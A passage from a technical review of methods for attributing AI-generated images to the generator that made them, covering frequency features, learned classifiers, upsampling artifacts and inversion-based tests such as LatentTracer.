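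The standard threshold also produced false matches with real cameras. Klier and Baier compared the generated images with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones, and the score exceeded 60 in every comparison for ChatGPT and in 61% of those for Firefly. An analyst following the usual procedure could have concluded that a generated picture came from a particular person's phone. An anomaly in the corner of the generated images caused the false matches. When Klier and Baier used only the centre of each image, the false matches disappeared, while the true matches still had median scores of about 3,400 and 85,000. They tested only 150 generated images, and they describe the phones as outdated.

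### Pixel counts, frequencies and learned features

Most later methods describe each image by a set of features and train a classifier to recognise the source from those features, rather than averaging residuals.

One kind of feature is a count of neighbouring pixel values. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, describe a method that Goebel and colleagues published in 2020. For each colour channel I, it fills in a table

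C(i, j) = number of positions where I[m, n] = i and I[m+1, n] = j

If pixels of value 100 often sit next to pixels of value 101, the entry C(100, 101) in the co-occurrence table is large. Three colour channels and four directions give 12 such tables, and a neural network uses them to identify the GAN.

Other methods use the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry texture. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). *PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the waves into 64 rings by how fine they are and averages the magnitude and phase within each ring. With three colour channels, this gives 384 numbers for an image of any size. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the combinations of these numbers that best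 separate the models.

Ricco and colleagues tested PRISM on 36,000 images that six models generated from 40 prompts, using different prompts for training and testing. Average accuracy was 92.0%, about 3 percentage points higher than with magnitude alone. On four existing datasets, accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 88.5%. They attribute the weakest results mainly to mixed resolutions and compressed file formats, which damage fine frequencies.

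A neural network can also learn features directly from the pixels, an approach that Yu, Davis and Fritz applied to GANs in 2019. Livne and colleagues developed the most accurate recent version. Their method cuts each image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, uses a small network to score every patch against every candidate model, and averages the scores. Its accuracy was 98.9% on the 25 generators in DRAGON and 95.0% on the 27 in OpenFake, a dataset of images collected online that were made with varied prompts and settings, some of them by closed commercial models.

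Small patches are important to this result. In a version of the experiment with fewer training images, a network that took in whole 1,024-pixel images was right 51.7% of the time. With 64-pixel patches, accuracy was 86.9% from a single patch and 98.6% from all the patches together. The network also seems to rely on the kind of fine detail found in a noise residual. Its accuracy held up when Livne and colleagues removed the low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, but collapsed when they removed the high ones. They also added a generated image's high frequencies to a real photograph, and the network increasingly attributed the photograph to that image's generator as they strengthened the addition.

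The paper does not test the method against someone trying to evade it. It also notes that DRAGON contains only one configuration per generator, so the results can't show how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from choices such as the number of denoising steps.

High accuracy can also depend on testing with the same kinds of subject used in training. For *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected about 640,000 images, covering ten kinds of subject and 31 recent generators. When the training images included every kind of subject, the best method they tested reached 97.5%. When they trained each method on a single kind of subject (cats, human faces or bedrooms) and tested it on the others, the best average was 71.3%. A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 89.7% to 22.1%. An older patch-based method fell from 93.8% to 69.9%, so using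 patches is not enough to solve the problem. *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a related experiment that changed only the style of the prompts, not the generators. The result indicated that the classifier was using visible content as well as low-level traces.

A classifier like this could fail on the newspaper's picture of a burning warehouse if its training images from generator A were mostly portraits. An investigator would do better to collect images of fires and buildings from each candidate generator before relying on the classifier's answer.

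### Fingerprints as deviations from real images

All these methods measure something that differs between generators, but none of them defines what a fingerprint is. Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, propose a definition. They start from the common hypothesis that realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. An imperfect generator produces images that lie slightly off this manifold. If x_G is a generated image, M is the manifold of the real data and x* is the point of M closest to x_G, then the deviation of the image is

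a(x_G) = x_G − x*

and the fingerprint of generator G is the set of deviations of all the images it can produce:

F_G = {a(x) : x ∈ S_G}

Song and colleagues call a(x_G) an "artifact", but it need not be a visible defect. Under this definition, a generator whose images all lie on the manifold has no fingerprint. That fits the ideal GAN of Goodfellow and colleagues, which reproduces its training distribution exactly. But a generator that makes only perfectly realistic churches also has no fingerprint, although its narrow output could help to identify it. Song and colleagues can capture this narrowness by instead measuring how far the real images lie from the generator's.

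Nobody can observe the manifold M directly, so the method uses the real images in the training set instead. For each generated image, it finds the nearest real image, subtracts it and passes the difference to a classifier. The experiments did this with pixels, frequencies and features from two pretrained networks. The nearest real image is a rough substitute for the nearest point on the manifold. Even a new photograph would differ from its nearest neighbour in the training set, so some of the measured deviation is ordinary variation in content.

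Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, try to get closer to the true manifold by taking its curvature into account. A straight line between two cities passes through the inside of the Earth, and its midpoint is not a place anyone could visit. In the same way, the plain average of several real images is usually a blur that lies off the manifold. Song and Itti train an autoencoder on real images and define the length of a path through its latent space as the length of the corresponding path through pixel space. The distance d between two images is then the length of the shortest such path. For each generated image, they take the k nearest real images x_1, …, x_k and find the point x* that minimises

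Σ d(x*, x_i)²

This point is a kind of average that stays on the manifold, and the deviation is again x_G − x*.

Both papers tested their methods on generators trained on four collections of real images:

| Attribution accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, as tested by Song and colleagues | 62.2 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| ManiFPT, best of four versions | 72.0 | 74.7 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
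| Curved distances (Song and Itti) | 78.2 | 74.7 | 65.8 | 67.1 |

Curved distances improved accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, but by 1 point or less on the three collections of faces. Song and Itti report larger gains because they compared their method only with the pixel and frequency versions of ManiFPT. Both methods are much less accurate than that of Livne and colleagues, although the generators and training sets differ too much for a direct comparison. The definition is more useful for making clear that a generator's fingerprint depends on which set of real images it is compared with.

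### Recognising a generator from a few examples

Classifiers usually need hundreds of labelled images from each generator, and new generators appear constantly. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a search problem instead. Its system, LIDA, stores a few images from each known generator, compares a new image with all of them, and attributes it to the source of the most similar one. The operator can register a new generator by adding a few of its images. Investigators can also inspect the retrieved images.

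LIDA compares images by their least significant bits. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and the last three record differences too small to notice. LIDA sets a value to 0 if these three digits are all zero and to 255 otherwise, so 200 (11001000) becomes 0 and 201 (11001001) becomes 255. This removes most of the image's content and leaves a noise-like pattern. LIDA trains a network to analyse such patterns from ordinary photographs, then briefly adapts it to the images in the database.

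On GenImage, a dataset with eight generators plus real photographs, LIDA identified the source 40.4% of the time with one example per generator and 54.0% with ten. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. With ten examples, LIDA correctly identified 98.5% of images from BigGAN, a GAN, but only 13.1% of those from Wukong, a diffusion model. On a second dataset, WildFake, it reached 62.3% with ten examples, after Wang and colleagues grouped together several diffusion models whose noise patterns were too similar to separate.

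When Livne and colleagues tested LIDA on newer generators, it scored 24.0% on DRAGON and 17.7% on OpenFake. They had trained their own network on hundreds of images from each of those generators but did not retrain LIDA's. Their test on GenImage is a fairer comparison, where they kept most of their trained network fixed and fitted only its last layer to a few examples. With ten examples per generator, their network was about 72% accurate, compared with 54% for LIDA. They had already trained their network on images from more than two dozen other generators, which suggests that training on many generators helps a network recognise a new one.

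### When the true source is not among the candidates

An open-world system has to return "unknown" when none of the candidates made the picture. Livne and colleagues therefore accept an attribution only if the top candidate's score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. They tested this rule by training their network on 17 of the OpenFake generators and treating the other 10 as unseen. The area under the curve of correct attributions against false positives averaged 0.875 over five random choices of the 17 generators, where a perfect system would score 1.

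The method was worst at rejecting fine-tuned versions of known models. If an unseen generator D is a fine-tuned version of A, it largely inherits A's fingerprint, and the network attributes D's images to A with high confidence, so raising the threshold doesn't help much. The answer is still useful for identifying the model family, but it could wrongly implicate A's developer in images produced by someone else's modified copy.

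Some systems add an explicit "unknown" class. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that this prevents overconfident errors, but that such methods focus on distinguishing known generators and do less to improve performance on difficult unseen ones. The paper proposes training with unlabelled images from the internet, which are likely to include some from uncatalogued generators.

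Once an investigator has labelled images from an unseen generator, adding that generator to the system is fairly easy. Livne and colleagues refitted the last layer of their 17-generator network to cover ten more, which took about two minutes. Accuracy was 85.1% on the new generators and fell from 95.8% to 93.3% on the original 17.

Even without labelled images, a program can group pictures that seem to share a source. Livne and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on images from the ten unseen generators without telling it how many generators there were, and it found seven groups. It separated DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3 cleanly, but grouped images from variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux with those from related models. *EchoTrace* (2026) presents a method for the same task with synthetic faces. Such a group doesn't identify the generator, but the newspaper could use it to learn that the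 warehouse picture and several other suspicious pictures probably came from the same generator or from close relatives. If the source of one picture is later identified, the investigator has a lead on the rest.

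## Where in the generator the fingerprint comes from

The fingerprint that Livne and colleagues transplanted between images is a fine texture, too faint to notice. The units that Bau and colleagues switched off in GANs had produced smears and broken walls. The same units could cause both, because a unit that occasionally ruins a picture might also leave a weak pattern in all the others. Some parts of a generator leave regular traces for well-understood reasons. The best-studied is upsampling, which enlarges a small grid of numbers into a bigger one.

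### Periodic traces from upsampling

A GAN's generator starts with small feature maps and doubles their width and height several times until they match the size of the image. Many early GANs did this with transposed convolution (also called deconvolution). The layer multiplies each value in the input map by a kernel, a small set of learned weights, and adds the products to a window of the output map. For the next value, it moves the window by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. Where windows overlap, their contributions add up.

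Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, pointed out that the windows overlap unevenly whenever the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride. Take a one-dimensional kernel of size 3 with a stride of 2, and suppose that four input values and all three weights equal 1. The first value adds 1 to positions 1 to 3, the next adds 1 to positions 3 to 5, and so on, which gives

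1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

A uniform input becomes stripes that repeat every two pixels. In two dimensions, the counts along each axis multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions while their neighbours receive two or one, and the stripes become a checkerboard.

Training could in principle cancel the pattern. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the odd positions away from the edges receive w₁ + w₃ and the even positions receive w₂, so the stripes vanish if w₂ = w₁ + w₃, as with ½, 1, ½. But meeting this condition restricts what the filters can do, and Odena and colleagues found that networks rarely learn to avoid the pattern completely. Even with a kernel of size 4, where every position gets two contributions, the learned weights often produce a milder pattern.

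The pattern also appeared in generators with random weights, before any training, so the architecture alone can cause it. Its spacing depended on which layers used transposed convolution. When the last two layers used it, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels, but only the two-pixel pattern remained when just the last layer did. This makes sense because the last layer enlarges its input, which stretches the previous layer's two-pixel pattern to four pixels. The visible pattern disappeared when every layer resized its input by simple interpolation before applying its filters.

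Fourier analysis shows the same effect as peaks in an image's spectrum. A pattern that repeats every p pixels produces peaks at multiples of 1/p cycles per pixel. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, explain where the extra high frequencies come from. Transposed convolution is equivalent to inserting a zero after each value and then filtering the result. If the original signal has N values a_j and Fourier transform â, the signal with zeros inserted has the transform

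â_up(k) = Σ a_j e^(−2πi·2jk/2N) = Σ a_j e^(−2πi·jk/N) = â(k mod N), for k = 0, …, 2N − 1

Upsampling by inserting zeros between values makes the original spectrum appear twice, with the second copy at high frequencies, where a smooth picture should have almost nothing. For example, the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which alternates as fast as a signal can. The filters that follow have to remove the copy. In a small test network, three layers of 3 by 3 filters failed to do so even when training penalised an incorrect spectrum, while three layers of 5 by 5 filters removed most of it. Upsampling by interpolation instead leaves the high frequencies too weak.

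By 2020 several leading GANs had switched to interpolation, which removed the visible checkerboards. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of several GANs and often still found a grid of peaks. To test whether upsampling was responsible, they trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom pictures, each with a different interpolation method. A linear classifier that used only the frequencies told generated images from real ones 98.24% of the time for the crudest method and 84.20% for the smoothest. A small neural network was right 100% of the time for all three, so smoother upsampling weakened the part of the trace that a linear classifier can use but did not remove the trace.

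Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, narrowed the location further. A feature map half as wide as the picture cannot hold the picture's finest detail, so they reasoned that errors at the highest frequencies must arise in or after the last upsampling step. They changed only that step in several GANs and retrained them. Every version that upsampled by inserting zeros had too much power at the highest frequencies, while 22 of the 24 versions that used interpolation had spectra close to those of real images. Images from the interpolating versions also evaded a detector that relied on the spectral discrepancy.

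This experiment comes closest to a causal test of one component's contribution to a trace, but retraining changes the weights of every layer, not just those in the modified step. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also judged the match by comparing curves that average the spectrum over all directions, which can hide isolated peaks. They measured how well a detector separated real from generated images, so their results don't show whether the modified GANs became harder to tell apart from one another.

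### How much of this carries over to diffusion models

In a latent diffusion model, the decoder does the upsampling. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports strong spectral peaks for Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE, but much weaker ones for ADM and DALL·E 2. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) links the positions of the peaks to the decoder. The peaks were at multiples of 1/4 for two latent diffusion models that enlarge the latent by a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 for one that enlarges it by a factor of 8.

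Training data can also leave a periodic trace. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in images from two diffusion models trained on LSUN bedrooms, which consists entirely of JPEG files. The same two designs did not reproduce the grid when trained on ImageNet, where it is barely visible. This complicates their comparison of decoders, because the model with a factor of 8 was trained on LSUN churches, and compression in those images might have contributed to its peaks.

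Images from recent generators still have spectral peaks. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, found them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, arranged differently for each generator. They also passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, without any diffusion, and found weaker peaks in the results. The autoencoder must have produced these peaks, since no other part of the generator processed the photographs.

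Most detectors barely depend on the peaks, even though they are easy to see. Mandelli and colleagues removed the peaks from generated images and reran five neural detectors that had performed well on the originals. One detector's success rate fell by about half on average and another's by 11% to 26%, but the other three changed by less than 10%. A simple detector that used only the peaks lost 69% to 97% of its success rate. All of these detectors separate real from generated images, so the same test on a model-attribution system could give different results.

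Detectors that look for one fixed pattern are also going out of date. *S^2F-Net* (2026) describes a trend towards smoother spectra, which weakens detectors built around the spectral peaks in early GAN outputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *EviDet* that upsampling leaves local traces in the outputs of both GANs and diffusion models, but a detector tied to one form of the trace gets worse when developers change the upsampling method or add later processing.

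The decoder cannot be the only source of the fingerprint. If the ten or so DRAGON generators that share an autoencoder made indistinguishable images, a classifier could only guess among them. Even if it identified the other 15 generators perfectly, its overall accuracy would be about (15 + 10 × 0.1)/25, or 64%. Livne and colleagues reached 98.9%. The denoising network, or the settings used with it, must therefore affect the final pixels.

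Shared parts make generators' fingerprints more alike. When Livne and colleagues grouped the OpenFake generators by their average features, most of the Flux family fell in one group, including HiDream, which reuses Flux's autoencoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has its own autoencoder, fell outside it. The number of denoising steps also affects the fingerprint. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that spectra differ between models and between step counts, and that the higher frequencies form mainly towards the end of denoising.

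### The same architecture with different fingerprints

If upsampling alone caused the fingerprint, two GANs with identical layers would leave identical fingerprints. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) tested this in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* by changing one aspect of a GAN at a time. They trained GANs on CelebA faces and LSUN bedrooms, all at 128 by 128 pixels. For each comparison, they trained a convolutional network on 100,000 images per source to identify which source an image came from, then tested it on another 10,000 per source. The sources always included real photographs.

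They first compared Progressive GAN with three other architectures. Next they kept to Progressive GAN and varied the training data, using a base set of 100,000 real images and ten other sets of the same size that differed from it by as little as one image or as many as all 100,000. Finally, they trained ten Progressive GANs on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. The table compares their classifier with the averaged residuals of Marra and colleagues.

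| Accuracy (%) by what differed between the GANs | Classifier, faces | Classifier, bedrooms | Averaged residuals, faces | Averaged residuals, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 99.43 | 98.58 | 86.61 | 67.84 |
| Training images | 99.50 | 97.66 | 92.28 | 70.55 |
| Random seed | 99.14 | 97.04 | 89.40 | 69.73 |

The classifier's accuracy stayed equally high however much the GANs' training sets overlapped, and changing a single image was enough to give a GAN its own fingerprint. Yu and colleagues explain that one different image changes one weight update, and because GAN training is unstable, the two networks end up with different weights. The classifier was not recognising the image itself in the output. As a check, they trained two GANs with the same seed and data, and the classifier told them apart no better than chance.

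Marra and colleagues had left open whether the same architecture trained on different pictures always gets a distinct fingerprint. It did in every case that Yu and colleagues tried, which largely answers the question. Their results also rule out upsampling as a complete explanation, because the ten networks with different seeds upsample in exactly the same way. The numerical example above suggests one way the weights could matter. The stripes repeat every two pixels whatever the weights are, but their strength depends on the gap between w₂ and w₁ + w₃, which will differ from one trained network to the next. Architecture would then determine where the peaks can be, and training would determine how strong they are. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

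Architecture still leaves a trace that networks with different weights share. *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on pictures of faces to recognise four GAN architectures and real photographs, then tested them on pictures of bedrooms from GANs with the same architectures but different training data. Accuracy fell from 99.44% to 65.18% for Yu and colleagues' classifier, and from 92.23% to 18.57%, about chance, for averaged residuals. The method that Yang and colleagues designed to ignore picture content reached 78.72%. Part of the fingerprint therefore comes from the architecture, but a classifier trained on one model per architecture also learns a lot that is specific to that model and its subject matter.

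Yang and colleagues extracted fingerprints from six versions of StyleGAN, ranging from the original to StyleGAN2, to see which design choices affect the fingerprint most. Changing the normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations, made the fingerprint look like a mixture of the two designs' fingerprints. Changing how the layers connect produced the full StyleGAN2 pattern. Doubling the number of feature maps had little visible effect. They compared the patterns by eye and reported no accuracy figures for this comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive.

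### Which parts of the picture carry the trace

Yu and colleagues used their ten Progressive GANs with different seeds to find out where in the image the distinguishing information lies. They trained separate classifiers on coarse versions of the images and on single bands of detail. Chance accuracy is about 9%, since the classifiers choose among ten GANs and real photographs. Accuracy was 95.50% on faces reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and still 67.44% at 8 by 8 pixels, where a face is little more than a blur. Classifiers trained on the band of fine detail at each of these sizes did better, reaching 98.52% and 78.74%.

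The result for tiny images is compatible with that of Livne and colleagues, whose classifier collapsed when they removed the high frequencies, because the two experiments measured different things. Livne and colleagues trained on complete images and filtered only the test images, which shows what a trained classifier uses. Yu and colleagues tested which frequency bands contain usable information by training a new classifier for each one. A classifier trained on complete images may not use a weak signal in the coarse structure if the fine detail contains a stronger one. The coarse signal might also come from the generator producing certain colours or poses slightly more often, which would have nothing to do with upsampling.

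Small areas of an image are also enough to identify its generator. For faces, accuracy was 99.24% when the classifier combined evidence from patches of 24 by 24 pixels, and 89.60% with patches of 10 by 10. Bedrooms needed larger patches, with accuracy of 95.94% at 52 by 52 but only 18.26% at 10 by 10. Livne and colleagues found something similar in recent generators when they cut a generated image's high frequencies into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, shuffled the blocks and added them to another picture. The classifier still tended to attribute the result to the generator that the blocks came from, although less strongly than without shuffling. Most of the signal is therefore a local texture that doesn't depend on the overall layout.

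Yu and colleagues altered the test images in several ordinary ways to see how fragile the fingerprint is. They then retrained the classifier on images altered in the same way and tested it again.

| Accuracy (%) on altered images | Faces, before retraining | Faces, after | Bedrooms, before retraining | Bedrooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 9.14 | 93.02 | 11.80 | 95.30 |
| Blurring | 49.64 | 97.20 | 74.48 | 96.68 |
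| Cropping | 46.80 | 98.28 | 86.20 | 97.30 |
| JPEG compression | 8.77 | 88.02 | 24.73 | 92.40 |
| Changed lighting | 94.02 | 98.66 | 62.21 | 97.36 |
| Random combination | 19.31 | 72.64 | 24.44 | 83.42 |

Noise and compression reduced accuracy on faces to chance, but retraining the classifier restored most of it. The alterations had therefore erased the features that the original classifier had learned to use, but left other differences between the GANs. Changing the lighting hardly affected accuracy on faces. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because it alters low frequencies and leaves fine detail almost untouched. The recovered accuracy depends on the investigator knowing what kind of alteration to expect, and none of the alterations was designed to fool this classifier.

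### Attribution without visible defects

Yu and colleagues worried that their classifier might be recognising each GAN's characteristic defects, such as smeared hair or lopsided eyes, rather than a hidden pattern. To test this, they used a measure of perceptual similarity to compare every generated test image with the real photographs. They selected the 10% that were closest to a real photograph, which looked better and had fewer artifacts, and ran the classifier on those images without retraining it.

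Removing the most visibly flawed images did not hurt attribution. Accuracy was 99.93% on the selected faces, compared with 99.14% on all faces, and 98.16% on the selected bedrooms, compared with 97.04% on all bedrooms. The averaged residuals of Marra and colleagues also did slightly better on the selected images, with 93.50% on faces and 74.49% on bedrooms.

Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the sources lay in the classifier's features, relative to the variation within each source. For faces, this ratio fell from 80.28 for the GANs' typical images to 15.63 for their best ones. The best images from different sources were therefore more alike, but still distinct enough for almost perfect attribution.

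This result, the best available evidence on the question, indicates that attribution does not need visible artifacts. The classifier was trained on ordinary, unselected images, so it could have learned to rely on defects, but then it should have done worse on images with few of them. A flawless picture of a burning warehouse could therefore be as easy for an investigator to trace as one with a smear in the smoke.

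Yu and colleagues selected images and left the generators unchanged, so their results don't show whether artifact units contribute to the fingerprint. A unit that causes a smear when it is strongly active may be weakly active in a clean picture, where it could add a faint pattern that a classifier would detect but a person wouldn't notice. The perceptual measure wouldn't filter out such images, because it favours pictures that look real. The selection also reduced the number of defects but may not have removed them all.

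If the artifact units were completely inactive in the selected images, the test would amount to a natural ablation that the fingerprint survived. Recording those units' activations would show whether they were inactive and would take fairly little effort, but Yu and colleagues were not studying individual units and did not record them.

Other evidence also suggests that the fingerprint is mostly independent of artifact units. Odena and colleagues found a periodic trace in networks with random weights, in which no unit had yet learned to produce anything. Chandrasegaran and colleagues traced errors at the highest frequencies to the last upsampling step, whereas Bau and colleagues and Tousi and colleagues found their artifact units in earlier layers, where feature maps are too coarse to contain such fine detail. An earlier unit can still affect fine texture indirectly, because later layers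 copy and filter its output. Artifact units could therefore well account for part of the fingerprint, but they are unlikely to be its main source.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The direct test is to ablate the artifact units, ablate equally many random units, and measure attribution after each. Progressive GAN is the obvious generator to use, because both the research on artifact units and the seed experiment of Yu and colleagues are based on it. A researcher would train ten Progressive GANs with different seeds and a classifier that can tell them apart, then find the set U of, say, 20 artifact units in one of them. Next the researcher would generate images from the same random inputs with U switched off, and again with each of many random sets R₁, …, R_m of 20 units from the same layer switched off. If A(S) is the share of images that the classifier still attributes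 to the correct GAN after ablating the set S, the quantity of interest is

D = (1/m) Σ A(R_i) − A(U)

Suppose accuracy is 99% with all units active, 96% on average after random ablations and 95% after ablating the artifact units. D is then 1 percentage point, and if individual random sets vary by more than that, the artifact units have no special role. If accuracy falls to 50% after ablating the artifact units but stays near 96% for the random sets, the artifact units carry much of the signal the classifier uses. If accuracy collapses in both cases, the signal may depend on many units jointly, or the classifier may fail on altered images of any kind.

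The random units should be about as active as the artifact units, which Bau and colleagues did not control for in their ablations. Switching off the random units should also change the pixels about as much as switching off the artifact units does. The researcher should report results separately for images with and without visible defects, since only the images without them show whether the units leave a hidden trace.

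A drop in accuracy could also mean that the fingerprint has changed rather than disappeared, as it did when compression defeated Yu and colleagues' classifier until they retrained it. Retraining wouldn't distinguish the two cases here, though. A GAN with 20 units switched off is in effect a slightly different GAN, and if changing one training image gives a network its own fingerprint, a retrained classifier would probably recognise the altered network too. A better check is to estimate the fingerprint before and after each ablation by averaging noise residuals, and then correlate the two estimates. If the correlation falls no further for the artifact units than for the random ones, the artifact units contribute no more than random units to the part of the fingerprint that averaging can capture.

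A limited literature search found no study that measured attribution after ablating artifact units. Tousi and colleagues came closest by comparing artifact units with random ones, but they scored the results by image quality and human ratings. Zhang and colleagues suppressed selected features of their detector, not of a generator, to check what the detector relied on.

If D is close to zero, a company could repair its generator by switching off the units that cause artifacts, and investigators could still trace its images with the fingerprint they already have. If D is large, the same repair would make the images harder to trace, even if nobody intended that. The experiment is harder to set up for diffusion models because nobody has identified a fixed set of artifact units in them to switch off.

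## Attribution by running the generator backwards

An investigator who has a generator's weights can test whether that generator made a picture. A program searches for an input that makes the generator reproduce the picture, a process called inversion. If the best reproduction is close enough, the investigator attributes the picture to that generator. This method doesn't require training a classifier on images from every candidate generator.

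### Searching for the input

Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, applied this idea to GANs. For a picture x and a generator G, the program looks for the input z that minimises the reconstruction error

L(z) = (1/n) ‖x − G(z)‖²

where n is the number of values in the picture. It starts from a random z and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

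z ← z − η · ∂L/∂z

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂z is the gradient, which the program calculates from the weights. Inversion works much like training a network, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. In practice, researchers use refined versions of this rule.

The wrong generator should reproduce an image less accurately than the one that made it. A Progressive GAN turns 512 numbers into the 3,145,728 values of a large colour image, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and two GANs trained separately are very unlikely to produce exactly the same set. The wrong generator can still come close. In one of Albright and McCloskey's examples, a small generator trained only on even digits produced a good likeness of a handwritten 9. A good likeness is therefore weak evidence, and attribution depends on how small the remaining error is.

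For each of 1,500 images, Albright and McCloskey ran the search on three face GANs and attributed the image to the GAN with the lowest error. This was correct for every image from two of the GANs and for 95% of those from a Progressive GAN. In the failures they examined, the search had got stuck at a poor solution, even though they had repeated it from 20 random starting points. The failed reconstructions looked wrong, so an analyst could have rejected them. This is an advantage over a classifier, which provides no reconstruction to inspect.

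Choosing the model with the lowest error only works if the true source is among the candidates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images*, instead tested whether an image came from one particular model or from any other source. Their method, RONAN, compares the error with a threshold. They prove that a threshold would separate the two cases perfectly if the search always found the best input. Each of the model's own images has an input that reproduces it exactly, so its lowest possible error is zero, while for any other image it is above zero. In practice, the search can get stuck, and saving an image rounds its pixel values, so even the model's own images have some error.

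RONAN sets its threshold to accept about 95% of the model's own images, based on 100 images that the investigator generates with the model. This controls how many of the model's images the test misses, but the false positive rate still depends on how well the model can reproduce images it didn't generate. RONAN also divides the model's reconstruction error by that of an unrelated reference model, because busy pictures are harder for any model to reproduce than plain ones.

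RONAN's accuracy averaged 95.3% when the other images came from models with different architectures, mostly small ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wang and colleagues tested only 40 pictures of Shiba dogs, half of them generated. RONAN classified 87.5% of these correctly, and 75% without the reference model.

### Inverting only the decoder

An overlapping team developed a version for latent diffusion models, called LatentTracer. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, write the generator as

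x = D(C(p, n))

where C is the denoising process, p is the prompt, n is the starting noise and D is the decoder. Inverting the whole generator would require the settings of C, such as the procedure used to remove noise, which the user chose and the investigator doesn't know. The decoder has no such settings and always turns the same latent into the same image. LatentTracer therefore searches only for the latent a whose decoded image D(a) is closest to x, and attributes x to the model if the remaining error is below a threshold t.

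The search needs a good starting point. The encoder is trained together with the decoder and roughly reverses it, so LatentTracer starts from the encoder's output for the image. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this starting point was on average 0.019 from the true latent, compared with 1.930 for a random one. Starting there cut the search from 400 steps to 100 and the time per image from 88.1 seconds to 21.8. It also separated the model's own images from others much better than a random start did. The search is still necessary, because the errors for the two groups of images overlapped heavily when the program used the encoder's output alone.

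To test LatentTracer, Wang and colleagues generated 500 images with each model from the same 50 prompts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model tested | Source of the other images | Own images accepted, of 500 | Other images wrongly accepted, of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2-base | 481 | 55 | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | 477 | 85 | 89.2% |
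| Stable Diffusion 2-base | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 480 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2-base | Stable Diffusion XL | 480 | 53 | 92.7% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2-base | 480 | 46 | 93.4% |

LatentTracer's accuracy averaged 93.4% over all the pairs tested, while RONAN was right only about half the time because it accepted nearly every image. Against real photographs, LatentTracer averaged 97.9%. The threshold fixes the share of a model's own images that are accepted, so that share barely changes from row to row and almost all the variation is in false positives. An investigator testing whether images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have wrongly attributed 17% of the Stable Diffusion XL images to it.

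### Decoders that can reproduce almost anything

LatentTracer works less well on newer models. *AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a different group, tested it on eight models and found an average accuracy of 70.4%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, accuracy was between 48% and 57%, close to guessing. For each of these two models, LatentTracer accepted about 96% of the model's own images but also at least 81% of the images from every other model.

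This happens because newer decoders reconstruct images more accurately. The reconstruction error was around 10⁻⁴ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but around 10⁻⁵ for FLUX, whether or not the model had generated the image. The proof behind RONAN still holds, but the gap it guarantees can be so small that differences in image complexity hide it. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error, as Albright and McCloskey did, could also go wrong, because FLUX's decoder might reproduce an image from Stable Diffusion 1.5 more exactly than the decoder that made it.

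AEDR replaces the search with two passes through the model's encoder E and decoder D:

x* = D(E(x)), x** = D(E(x*))

ratio = ‖x* − x‖² / ‖x** − x*‖²

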